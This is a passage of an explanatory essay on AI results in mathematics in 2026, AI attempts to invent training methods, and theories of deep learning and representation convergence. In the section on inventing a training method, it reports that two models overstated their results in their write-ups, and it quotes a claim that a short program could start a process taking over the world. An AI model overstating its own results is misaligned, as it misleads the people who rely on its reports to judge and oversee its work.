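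*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the first change saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because computer scientists had used the assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. The model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Their ability to do so is only indirect evidence that the argument isn't far from concepts specialists already had.

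Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures, one about restriction and one about Kakeya sets. People had posed all three, so the result doesn't show whether models can ask good questions. A check in Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't show whether the ideas are new.

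### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in estimates of how many primes there are below x, and the height of the wave is roughly x to the power of the zero's real part. At x = 10¹², a zero with a real part of 0.5 gives a wave of about a million, whereas one at 0.6 would give about 16 million.

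In August, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude drew on decades of research by mathematicians. Mathematicians soon took up the result, and *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof from September and a slightly higher figure from October.

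On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how far a zero can be from the expected line. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had toyed with but not managed to put together. So the proof was an extraordinary achievement made largely from familiar ideas.

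Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, in a four-page note with 17 million lines of Lean code. Two groups of specialists confirmed the next day that the code was correct. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then outpaced him and supplied key steps.

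One of these steps concerns theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing how long a chain of these lifts should be, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He also admits that he hasn't mastered all the mathematics in the proof. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a fast horse (New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

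Mathematicians have since explained parts of the argument. In December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, that reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) outlines how it works:

1. Define a weighted sum over primes that records how they are distributed, and evaluate it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on.
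2. Multiply the value at j⁴ by 4j³. This is roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so each sample stands in for the numbers that follow it.
3. Show that any zero off the line would make the running total swing above a certain limit.
4. Conclude that if the total stays below the limit, every zero is on the line.

Holtz's note doesn't prove the hardest part, that the total stays below the limit. The Lean proof uses the theta lifts there. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of its central ideas as constructing objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. For example, zero is the only whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size.

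In March, Tao expected that the proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Keating's first impression was that Claude had used "completely different ingredients" from those in the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was conceptual theory-building and how much used existing techniques.

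Tao was more critical after the announcement. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." This was a fair complaint about 17 million lines of code, but it is becoming less true. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a 76,000-line version. Rubinstein's account connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, all long familiar to mathematicians. The evidence so far therefore fits Tao's second possibility, a new connection, better than his first.

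A new connection refutes the strict claim that language models only copy. Benson-Tilsen's distinction is about where a system gets an idea, and Alpöge says he got the length of the chain from Claude. Such a connection doesn't refute the narrower claim that models seldom originate the kind of concepts that mathematicians build whole theories on.

### Inventing a training method

Models train on so much published mathematics that it is hard to tell which ideas in their proofs are original. Epoch AI ran a cleaner test for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully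 solve the task. Their scores are much weaker evidence of originality because they had already been exposed to the human method.

By contrast, models of the same generation had produced July's results in mathematics. That month, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in about an hour. One possible reason for the difference is that a proof is either right or wrong and a model can check its steps as it goes, whereas an experiment on a training method costs more, takes longer and may give an ambiguous result.

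Public records show a similar split. In August METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that mathematics had probably accelerated too, but it saw no clear change in how quickly people improve algorithms. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI was credited with five contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the progress. METR finds this puzzling and suggests that people may have spent less on AI for such problems, that the problems may suit models less well, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

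These results bear on Demski's second answer to Mateusz, that AI could help repair its own remaining flaws. METR estimates that AI already speeds up work at Anthropic, but models can do much useful coding and testing without inventing a new method. Epoch AI tested only one task, and stronger models have appeared since, but its test is the best evidence that the weakness Benson-Tilsen described persisted into autumn 2026.

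### Which predictions held up?

The most sceptical expectations about mathematics were wrong. Demski had noticed that errors in models' proofs seemed to get harder to spot with each new version instead of disappearing. Proof-checking software now catches those errors when a model can write its argument in Lean. Benson-Tilsen predicted that models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own within a few years. If mathematics counts as science, the unit distance result contradicts his prediction, since the model worked alone and one of the mathematicians who reviewed its proof credited AI with "original ingenious ideas".

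Mathematicians and forecasters were also too cautious. In October Tao guessed that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that AI or people would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

Benson-Tilsen's predictions about data and concepts both still stand. When a reader asked whether AI's solutions to some of Erdős's smaller problems had changed his mind, he answered "very little". He said that proving something new is a much broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians then find interesting. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building further theory on them, though he wouldn't treat even that as conclusive.

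That condition is stricter than solving a famous problem, but he had named originating concepts as the important test before the results of 2026, so he isn't just raising the standard in response to them. Some people inside the AI companies made the same distinction. Alberto reports that after OpenAI published ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the model behind them wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

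Mathematicians have begun to build on what models produce, so far mainly by reusing techniques and results. They used the unit distance technique on the sum-product conjecture and improved the August result on zeta zeros. In late November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method behind the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions. If mathematicians also started to adopt new definitions and research questions that models had proposed, that would be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's prediction.

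Other critics object that the Riemann proof doesn't give people understanding. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that it doesn't answer "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which has nothing to do with mountaineering. When Claude tried to write the proof out in ordinary language, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge judged it unreadable, which supports their complaint. But originating an idea and explaining it are different abilities, and many people have had good ideas that somebody else had to make clear.

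## Would a theory of learning amount to a theory of minds?

Claude's developers know the code that trained it, but the code alone doesn't explain why Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts of a particular length. A theory of deep learning might not explain it either, because people use "theory of deep learning" to mean theories of quite different things.

A theory of the training process would describe how a network changes as it learns. One test of such a theory is whether a researcher could use it to calculate, from measurements of a body of text and without training any models, a scaling exponent such as the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for model size. The online essay *thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that this would be a good test because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture (the network's design) and the training algorithm together. A correct prediction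 would therefore suggest that the theory uses the right concepts.

A theory of one trained system would explain how that system turns inputs into outputs. The account of the modular addition network is a small example. Suppose we disabled all of its five circles except the one with steps of 14. For 60 + 70, the wrong answers 9 and 25 would then score within 0.2% of the right answer, 17, while 16 and 18 would score about 29% less. The damaged network should therefore confuse 17 with numbers eight away from it much more often than with its neighbours.

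A theory of minds would have to cover systems that came about in different ways. For example, suppose a crow, a child and a neural network have each learned to put some items in order. Given a few measurements of each, the theory might predict how much of that order each will forget when it learns a conflicting one. Someone could completely explain how transformers are trained and still be unable to predict anything about the crow.

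### The training recipe as an explanation

A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of parameters, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conclude that for now we understand a network best through its architecture, loss and learning rule. In the same year, Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists study brains through the same three components.

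The argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed into a few rules. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve a player's game.

Object recognition is harder to compress, because adults know about 30,000 categories of object and many separate facts about each, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They couldn't have worked these facts out from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording think that most of what a trained network or an adult brain contains is information like this, which came from the world and can't be compressed. The rules by which the network or brain learned it may be short enough to understand.

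Some neuroscientists hope for a description between these levels, just as we can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without mentioning its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated skills, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of events since the animal's birth. They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works.

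The recipe is more useful for building a different network. But it is short partly because it leaves out the data, and reading it doesn't tell us what training will produce. Nanda and colleagues learned about the circles by examining the trained addition network, not its training code. Their result also shows that a trained network can have a compact description, at least when its task is as regular as addition.

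With brains, researchers don't have the recipe and must infer it from the results. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. Recordings of these representations are therefore weak evidence about which recipe the brain follows.

### A mechanics of learning

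The recipe would explain much more if we could calculate its results. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, and call it "learning mechanics". They use the comparison with gases for a more modest purpose than the neuroscientists do. They want to predict overall quantities such as the loss, and don't expect to summarise everything a network knows.

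Some of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Take a network without nonlinear steps that has to learn two independent patterns, each through a pair of weights that it multiplies together. Let u be the product of one pair and s the value it should reach. If the two weights start equal and the steps are very small, then for a squared-error loss

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

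The product u grows slowly near zero, speeds up as it increases, then slows again as it approaches s. Suppose one pattern has s = 3, another has s = 1, and both products start at 0.001. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the network has half learned the strong pattern at time 1.3 and the weak one at time 3.5. At time 2, it has learned 98% of the strong pattern and only 5% of the weak one.

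Saxe and colleagues published this kind of solution in 2014. It shows how learning can happen in stages while the data and the procedure stay the same, and its derivation doesn't use free energy. So the stages that Hoogland and colleagues saw in small transformers are not by themselves evidence for singular learning theory over other theories of training.

Simon and colleagues also show that a setting that looks like a technical detail can decide what kind of learning takes place. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three units it was imitating, so its internal features adapted to the task. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the features did not adapt because tiny changes in the weights were enough to correct the output.

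Developers already use some of this theory. Normally the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model is too high for a large one. Theorists worked out scaling rules for very wide networks that keep the best rate nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model, with less compute, and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical sizes.

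Learning mechanics can't yet predict scaling exponents, at least not across realistic settings. It also lacks a general way to solve networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters, and an agreed definition of a feature. The largest gap may be in the theory of data. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by someone who works in the field and likes the programme, says its writer has yet to find a satisfying one. The closest attempt the writer knows of assumes that the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. That might be roughly true of a house's price, but surely not of the next word in a novel.

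Even a finished learning mechanics would not be a theory of minds, according to its supporters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology and expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

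They do hope the theory will help explain biological intelligence, just as aerodynamics grew out of work on aeroplanes and then helped explain how birds fly. Aerodynamics applies to both because birds and aeroplanes fly through the same air. A theory of SGD would apply to brains only as far as brains learn in a similar way, and nobody has established how similar the two are.

### From data to behaviour

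Supporters of singular learning theory try to explain behaviour more directly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a chain in which patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training towards certain internal structures, and those structures determine what the network does with new inputs.

The internal structure matters because more than one solution often fits the training data. Suppose a network learns to identify leap years from examples between 1901 and 2099. The rule "divisible by 4" gives the same answers for these years as the full rule, which excludes century years not divisible by 400, because the only century year in that range is 2000. We can't tell from the training loss which rule the network has learned, but the two rules give different answers for 2100.

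The free energy formula favours whichever rule has the lower learning coefficient, presumably the short one. If we add the year 1900 to the data, the short rule makes mistakes, and a Bayesian learner should switch to the full rule once it has seen enough examples. Predicting from the data alone what a real network will answer for 2100 would test the whole chain, and the evidence for its links is uneven:

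| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| From data to landscape | True by definition, since the loss is an average over the data |
| From landscape to the solution that training finds | Proved for Bayesian learners with enough examples; for SGD, a hypothesis with some support from experiments |
| From the landscape around a solution to its internal structure | Measured in small transformers; only partial agreement in a model with a billion parameters |
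| From internal structure to behaviour on new inputs | Worked out for a few small networks; hoped for in general |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that the connection between structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified". They compare AI developers to chemical engineers, who choose ingredients and conditions to get a particular product. Developers can choose data and training settings to get a particular loss, but they don't know in advance what else the system will be able to do.

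The chain would become part of a theory of minds if it also held for animals. It might, because the structure could come from the world rather than from the learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, who argue that the internal structure of both brains and artificial networks mirrors the structure of what they learn from. If so, crows and networks that face similar problems should develop similar structure even though their learning rules differ.

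### Complete data about a known system

Any theory of a trained system also depends on whether researchers can recognise the system's structure in their measurements. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Using a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and every connection between them, they recorded the processor's activity as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

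They first removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for those games, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

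Other methods were misleading in similar ways. How often some transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly connected with brightness. The average activity of whole regions had brain-like rhythms, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions got some of the connections right and missed others. A method for summarising all the activity at once did find the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But none of these results came close to explaining the chip as electrical engineering students learn it, as a device that repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

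A processor differs from a brain in many ways, and Jonas and Kording accept that their experiment was crude. They say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Nanda and colleagues had roughly this situation with modular addition, which may be one reason they succeeded.

The study supports part of Furman's claim that a tidy network can look messy to someone with the wrong tools. But engineers designed the chip in tidy modules, and no one has designed the inside of a language model. The study also gives reason for caution about results such as the tens of thousands of candidate structures that singular learning theorists have found in a billion-parameter model. Some of these could be real patterns that explain as little of the computation as the chip's rhythms do. Researchers could check how often this happens by testing their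 methods on networks whose workings they already know.

### Hänni's objection

Kaarel Hänni thinks theories of this kind could succeed and still not explain minds. He would agree with Lillicrap and Kording that a short program can produce a very capable system. He is pretty sure that some 1,000-line program, run on an ordinary laptop with internet access, would start a process that took over the world fairly quickly. But he denies that knowing the program means understanding what it produces.

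In *general intelligence is not that definite*, he illustrates the difference with a cube. Anyone can specify one, but it isn't obvious that its 24 rotations match the 24 ways of ordering four objects. (The objects are the cube's four long diagonals, which every rotation rearranges.) If a cube has properties that we can overlook, a system that keeps rebuilding itself will have many more. His argument runs roughly as follows:

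1. To solve hard problems with a feasible amount of computation, a system has to keep finding better ways to think.
2. Once it has found them, it thinks with them as well as about them. A student new to linear algebra translates each problem into familiar terms, but later thinks directly in vectors and the operations on them.
3. The system therefore comes to consist largely of things it has found for itself.
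4. Someone who understands only the original design doesn't understand those things.

Hänni concludes that a system with a fixed and well-understood way of thinking won't get far. For example, a program could find proofs by listing every string of symbols and checking whether each is a valid proof. We would understand this program completely. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and interesting proofs are usually much longer.

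He compares understanding a mind to understanding evolution. Someone could know the position and momentum of every atom when life began without knowing what evolution would be doing billions of years later. He thinks minds are even harder to predict, because they actively look for new ways to think.

For the same reason, he thinks it explains little to call a mind an approximation to an ideal reasoner such as Solomonoff induction. Calling a mathematician an approximation to the program that lists all proofs leaves out every concept and method the mathematician uses to find one. Similarly, an "approximate universal predictor" given weather data might turn out to be a species that evolves, develops language and physics, and invents computers to run its forecasts. The label would be accurate but would omit almost everything worth knowing about how the species produces those forecasts.

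Hänni published the argument in March 2025 in a series of notes called *An Advent of Thought*. He says he is at least 85% confident in a typical claim, but warns that many of the claims are likely to be right or wrong together. He is less sure of the strongest version, and doesn't rule out that some fully understood system could prove Fermat's last theorem with less computation than would fit in the galaxy.

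Current models fit his argument so far. Their developers understand the training procedure, and the models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but nobody can explain in detail how the models do it. This doesn't show that an explanation is impossible, since researchers have had only a few years to look for one.

### A finite algorithm with endless results

One reader of Hänni's notes replied that the human genome builds a learning algorithm, which is something finite to understand. There may be no end to the facts and ways of thinking that a mind can acquire, but the algorithm can find all of them. The reader thinks people could understand such an algorithm and explain why it works.

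There would be no single best way to learn. Suppose a learner has seen A, B and C in that order 72 times, and then twice sees A and B without C. If it gives every case equal weight, it will put the probability of C next time at 97%. If it counts only the last five cases, the figure is 60%. Which weighting is better depends on how often the world changes. The reader argues that we don't need the best settings. Nobody found them for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, and it still came to play far better than any person.

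Hänni answered that people today do mathematics with much more than evolution gives a newborn. If we say that the newborn's algorithm can turn itself into any better system, then that algorithm explains much less of how an adult thinks. Another reader objected that nobody has written the algorithm down.

The first reader's reply works well for a theory of the training process. If we understood the algorithm, we would know why a system can learn mathematics at all, and perhaps how fast. The reply does not work for a theory of the trained system, because the adult's concepts are in what the algorithm has learned. Similarly, AlphaZero's designers could explain its training but not its moves.

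Hänni's comparison with evolution also suggests a kind of theory that his objection doesn't exclude. Biologists can't predict which species will evolve, but they can explain why so many species have about equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and they produce 160 offspring. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring each and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and males will become more common until the numbers are about equal. This argument applies even to undiscovered species and requires no knowledge of their anatomy.

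A theory of minds could contain results like this. It might predict that learners from changeable environments, whether animals or networks, will give more weight to recent events, however different their ideas are. Learning mechanics and singular learning theory could supply some of these results if they depend on features that all learners share. But Hänni notes that people who want to understand intelligence, especially to make AI safe, usually want to know how a mind will develop over the long run. General results about forgetting would be little help in predicting which new ways of thinking that mind will invent.

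## Do different learning systems arrive at the same internal structure?

If Rogers and McClelland are right that a learner's internal structure reflects what it learns from, very different learners should come to represent the same world similarly. That shared structure would give a general theory of minds something to describe. Without it, each kind of learner may need its own theory.

### Comparing two networks

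*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and larger networks, according to the hypothesis, recover more of the reality behind them.

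Each network arranges its internal values in its own way, so we can't compare two networks number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which pictures each network represents as similar. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, so we can find the ten other pictures whose lists are most similar. We then do the same for that picture with a second network. If three pictures appear in both sets of ten, the score for that picture is 0.3, and the score for the two networks is the average over all pictures. The method also works for a vision network and a language model, if the vision network receives the pictures and the language model receives their captions.

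Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

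They expected convergence partly because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, and partly because simplicity bias should lead large networks to the same simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur together, and the best such network places two items so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

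log [P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))]

For example, if forks appear in 2% of scenes, knives in 2% and both together in 1%, the ratio is 0.01/(0.02 × 0.02) = 25, and its natural logarithm is 3.2. A network trained on the scenes and another trained on perfect reports of them would both arrive at 3.2. The proof assumes that scenes and reports match one-to-one. But real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as "I believe in free speech", have no obvious picture.

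### What survived the re-tests

Large networks can appear similar even when they have nothing in common. A wide network describes each picture with many numbers, and with only 1,024 pictures, some similarity measures pick up chance resemblances. Depth also makes a good match by chance more likely, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs.

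Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by rerunning the analysis many times with pictures paired with the wrong captions and seeing how high the scores went. The correlation between a model's language ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

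*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) identified another problem, which is that two networks can agree on nearest neighbours just because the collection is small. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both networks pick it. In a collection of millions, the vision network may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million, the score for one pair of a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure could still detect agreement in the larger collection.

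Agreement was stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language networks therefore agree on broad groups, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the members of each group differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models also did not follow the original trend when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

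*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a wider form of agreement. For each network, the study linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. All 204 pairs of vision and language networks shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. Distances again agreed much less. When shared links counted for less if their lengths differed, with a 10% difference removing about 60% of a link's weight, agreement fell to 35% of its former value. The study used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as the original, so its result doesn't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine detail.

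### Shared data and brains

Even the coarse agreement can be explained without a common reality. People took the photographs, chose which ones to publish and wrote the captions, so both kinds of network learn from human interests and categories. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the shared structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation.

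Networks can also become more alike without learning their task. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained small networks with 100 different combinations of fixed settings. They measured how little information the learned representation carried about those settings, on a scale where 1 means none. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training, but it still reached about 0.85 when they scrambled the order of the targets. Convergence that begins before a network has learned the structure of its data can't be evidence that the network has found that structure.

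Comparisons with brains could help, because a brain doesn't learn by SGD on web pages. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the Platonic hypothesis: if scale and ability bring models closer to a representation that brains share, they should also make models more similar to brains. A positive result from human readers would be hard to interpret, though, since people like them wrote the training text. Monkeys are a better comparison. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex better. But people had labelled the training pictures, and monkeys' eyes and visual systems are very like ours. Very different networks also predict the visual brain almost equally well, which may mean that the networks have converged or that the comparison is too coarse to tell them apart.

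### A gas and its temperature

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a theoretical reason to expect convergence. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of any part of the world have no effect on things far away, so many kinds of mind will learn the same summaries of the details that do.

A gas is the standard example. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Collisions soon scramble these details, and predicting the pressure on the container requires only the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas. If the temperature rises from 300 to 330 kelvin in a sealed, rigid container, the pressure rises by 10%.

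Temperature is a good summary of a gas for two reasons. First, we can recover it from many different parts of the gas. If two observers each measure the speeds of a different million molecules, their temperature estimates will usually differ by less than one kelvin. Second, once we know the temperature, knowing the speeds of one million molecules doesn't help us predict the speeds of another million.

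Wentworth and David Lorell show that these properties limit how far two minds can disagree. Suppose Ann's summary accounts for every connection between the two halves of a gas, while Bob uses a number that he can work out from either half alone. Once Ann's summary is fixed, the halves vary independently. But Bob gets the same number from either half, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Ann's summary therefore determines Bob's number, even if she has never thought of it.

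The theorem doesn't show that Ann and Bob store their summaries in the same form, or that every concept resembles temperature. Whether a joke is funny depends on both the joke and the mind that hears it, so a mind built differently might have no use for our concept of humour. The hypothesis is most convincing for physical quantities and ordinary objects, and less so for concepts that depend on how people are made.

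### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals. This result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent system needs no internal model because it can keep checking the world itself.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained or designed.

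The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Imagine a robot that can push a sticky door, which opens with a probability p that we don't know:

1. Offer the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. In ten pushes, the door must open at most r times, or it must open more than r times. The robot has to commit to one by pressing a left or right button first.
2. Repeat the offer for every r from 0 to 10.
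3. Note where the robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot therefore switches at r = 7. It would switch there only if p were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so we have learned p fairly well without looking inside the robot. With 100 pushes, the range is only about 0.01 wide. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

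An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong place. For such agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 10,001 steps must estimate the probability to within about 0.02. But an agent whose goals depend only on the result of its next action doesn't need a model, because it only has to identify the action most likely to work.

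Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, agents that act partly at random (if δ is below one half), and agents with a smaller range of goals.

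The theorem implies that two general agents in the same environment must both contain the environment's probabilities, which gives a theory of minds some shared content. But the agents may organise those probabilities as differently as the two skull networks organised the same picture. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, just as Block's table could hold a conversation. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding out whether a particular system does so requires separate tests.

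### The shape of an ideal predictor's beliefs

For some data, theory predicts how a system's internal representations are arranged as well as what they contain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a source that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. One simple source emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts listening at an unknown point should first give each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third.

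If the first symbol is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The listener should therefore assign probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second symbol is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit. The listener now knows the position exactly and can predict 0, then 1.

Each set of three probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The ideal beliefs after every possible sequence form a pattern that depends only on the source, so any ideal predictor must move through the same pattern, whatever it is made of. For another source with three hidden states, the pattern is a fractal.

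Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on that source and looked for the triangle among the 64 numbers that represent each position in its final layer. A linear map recovered the fractal, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the fractal disappeared, so the map hadn't just imposed the shape.

The network also kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next symbol. With the 0-1-random source, both symbols are equally likely at the start and again after the sequence 10, but the listener should hold different beliefs about the symbols after that. In a source with many such cases, the distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

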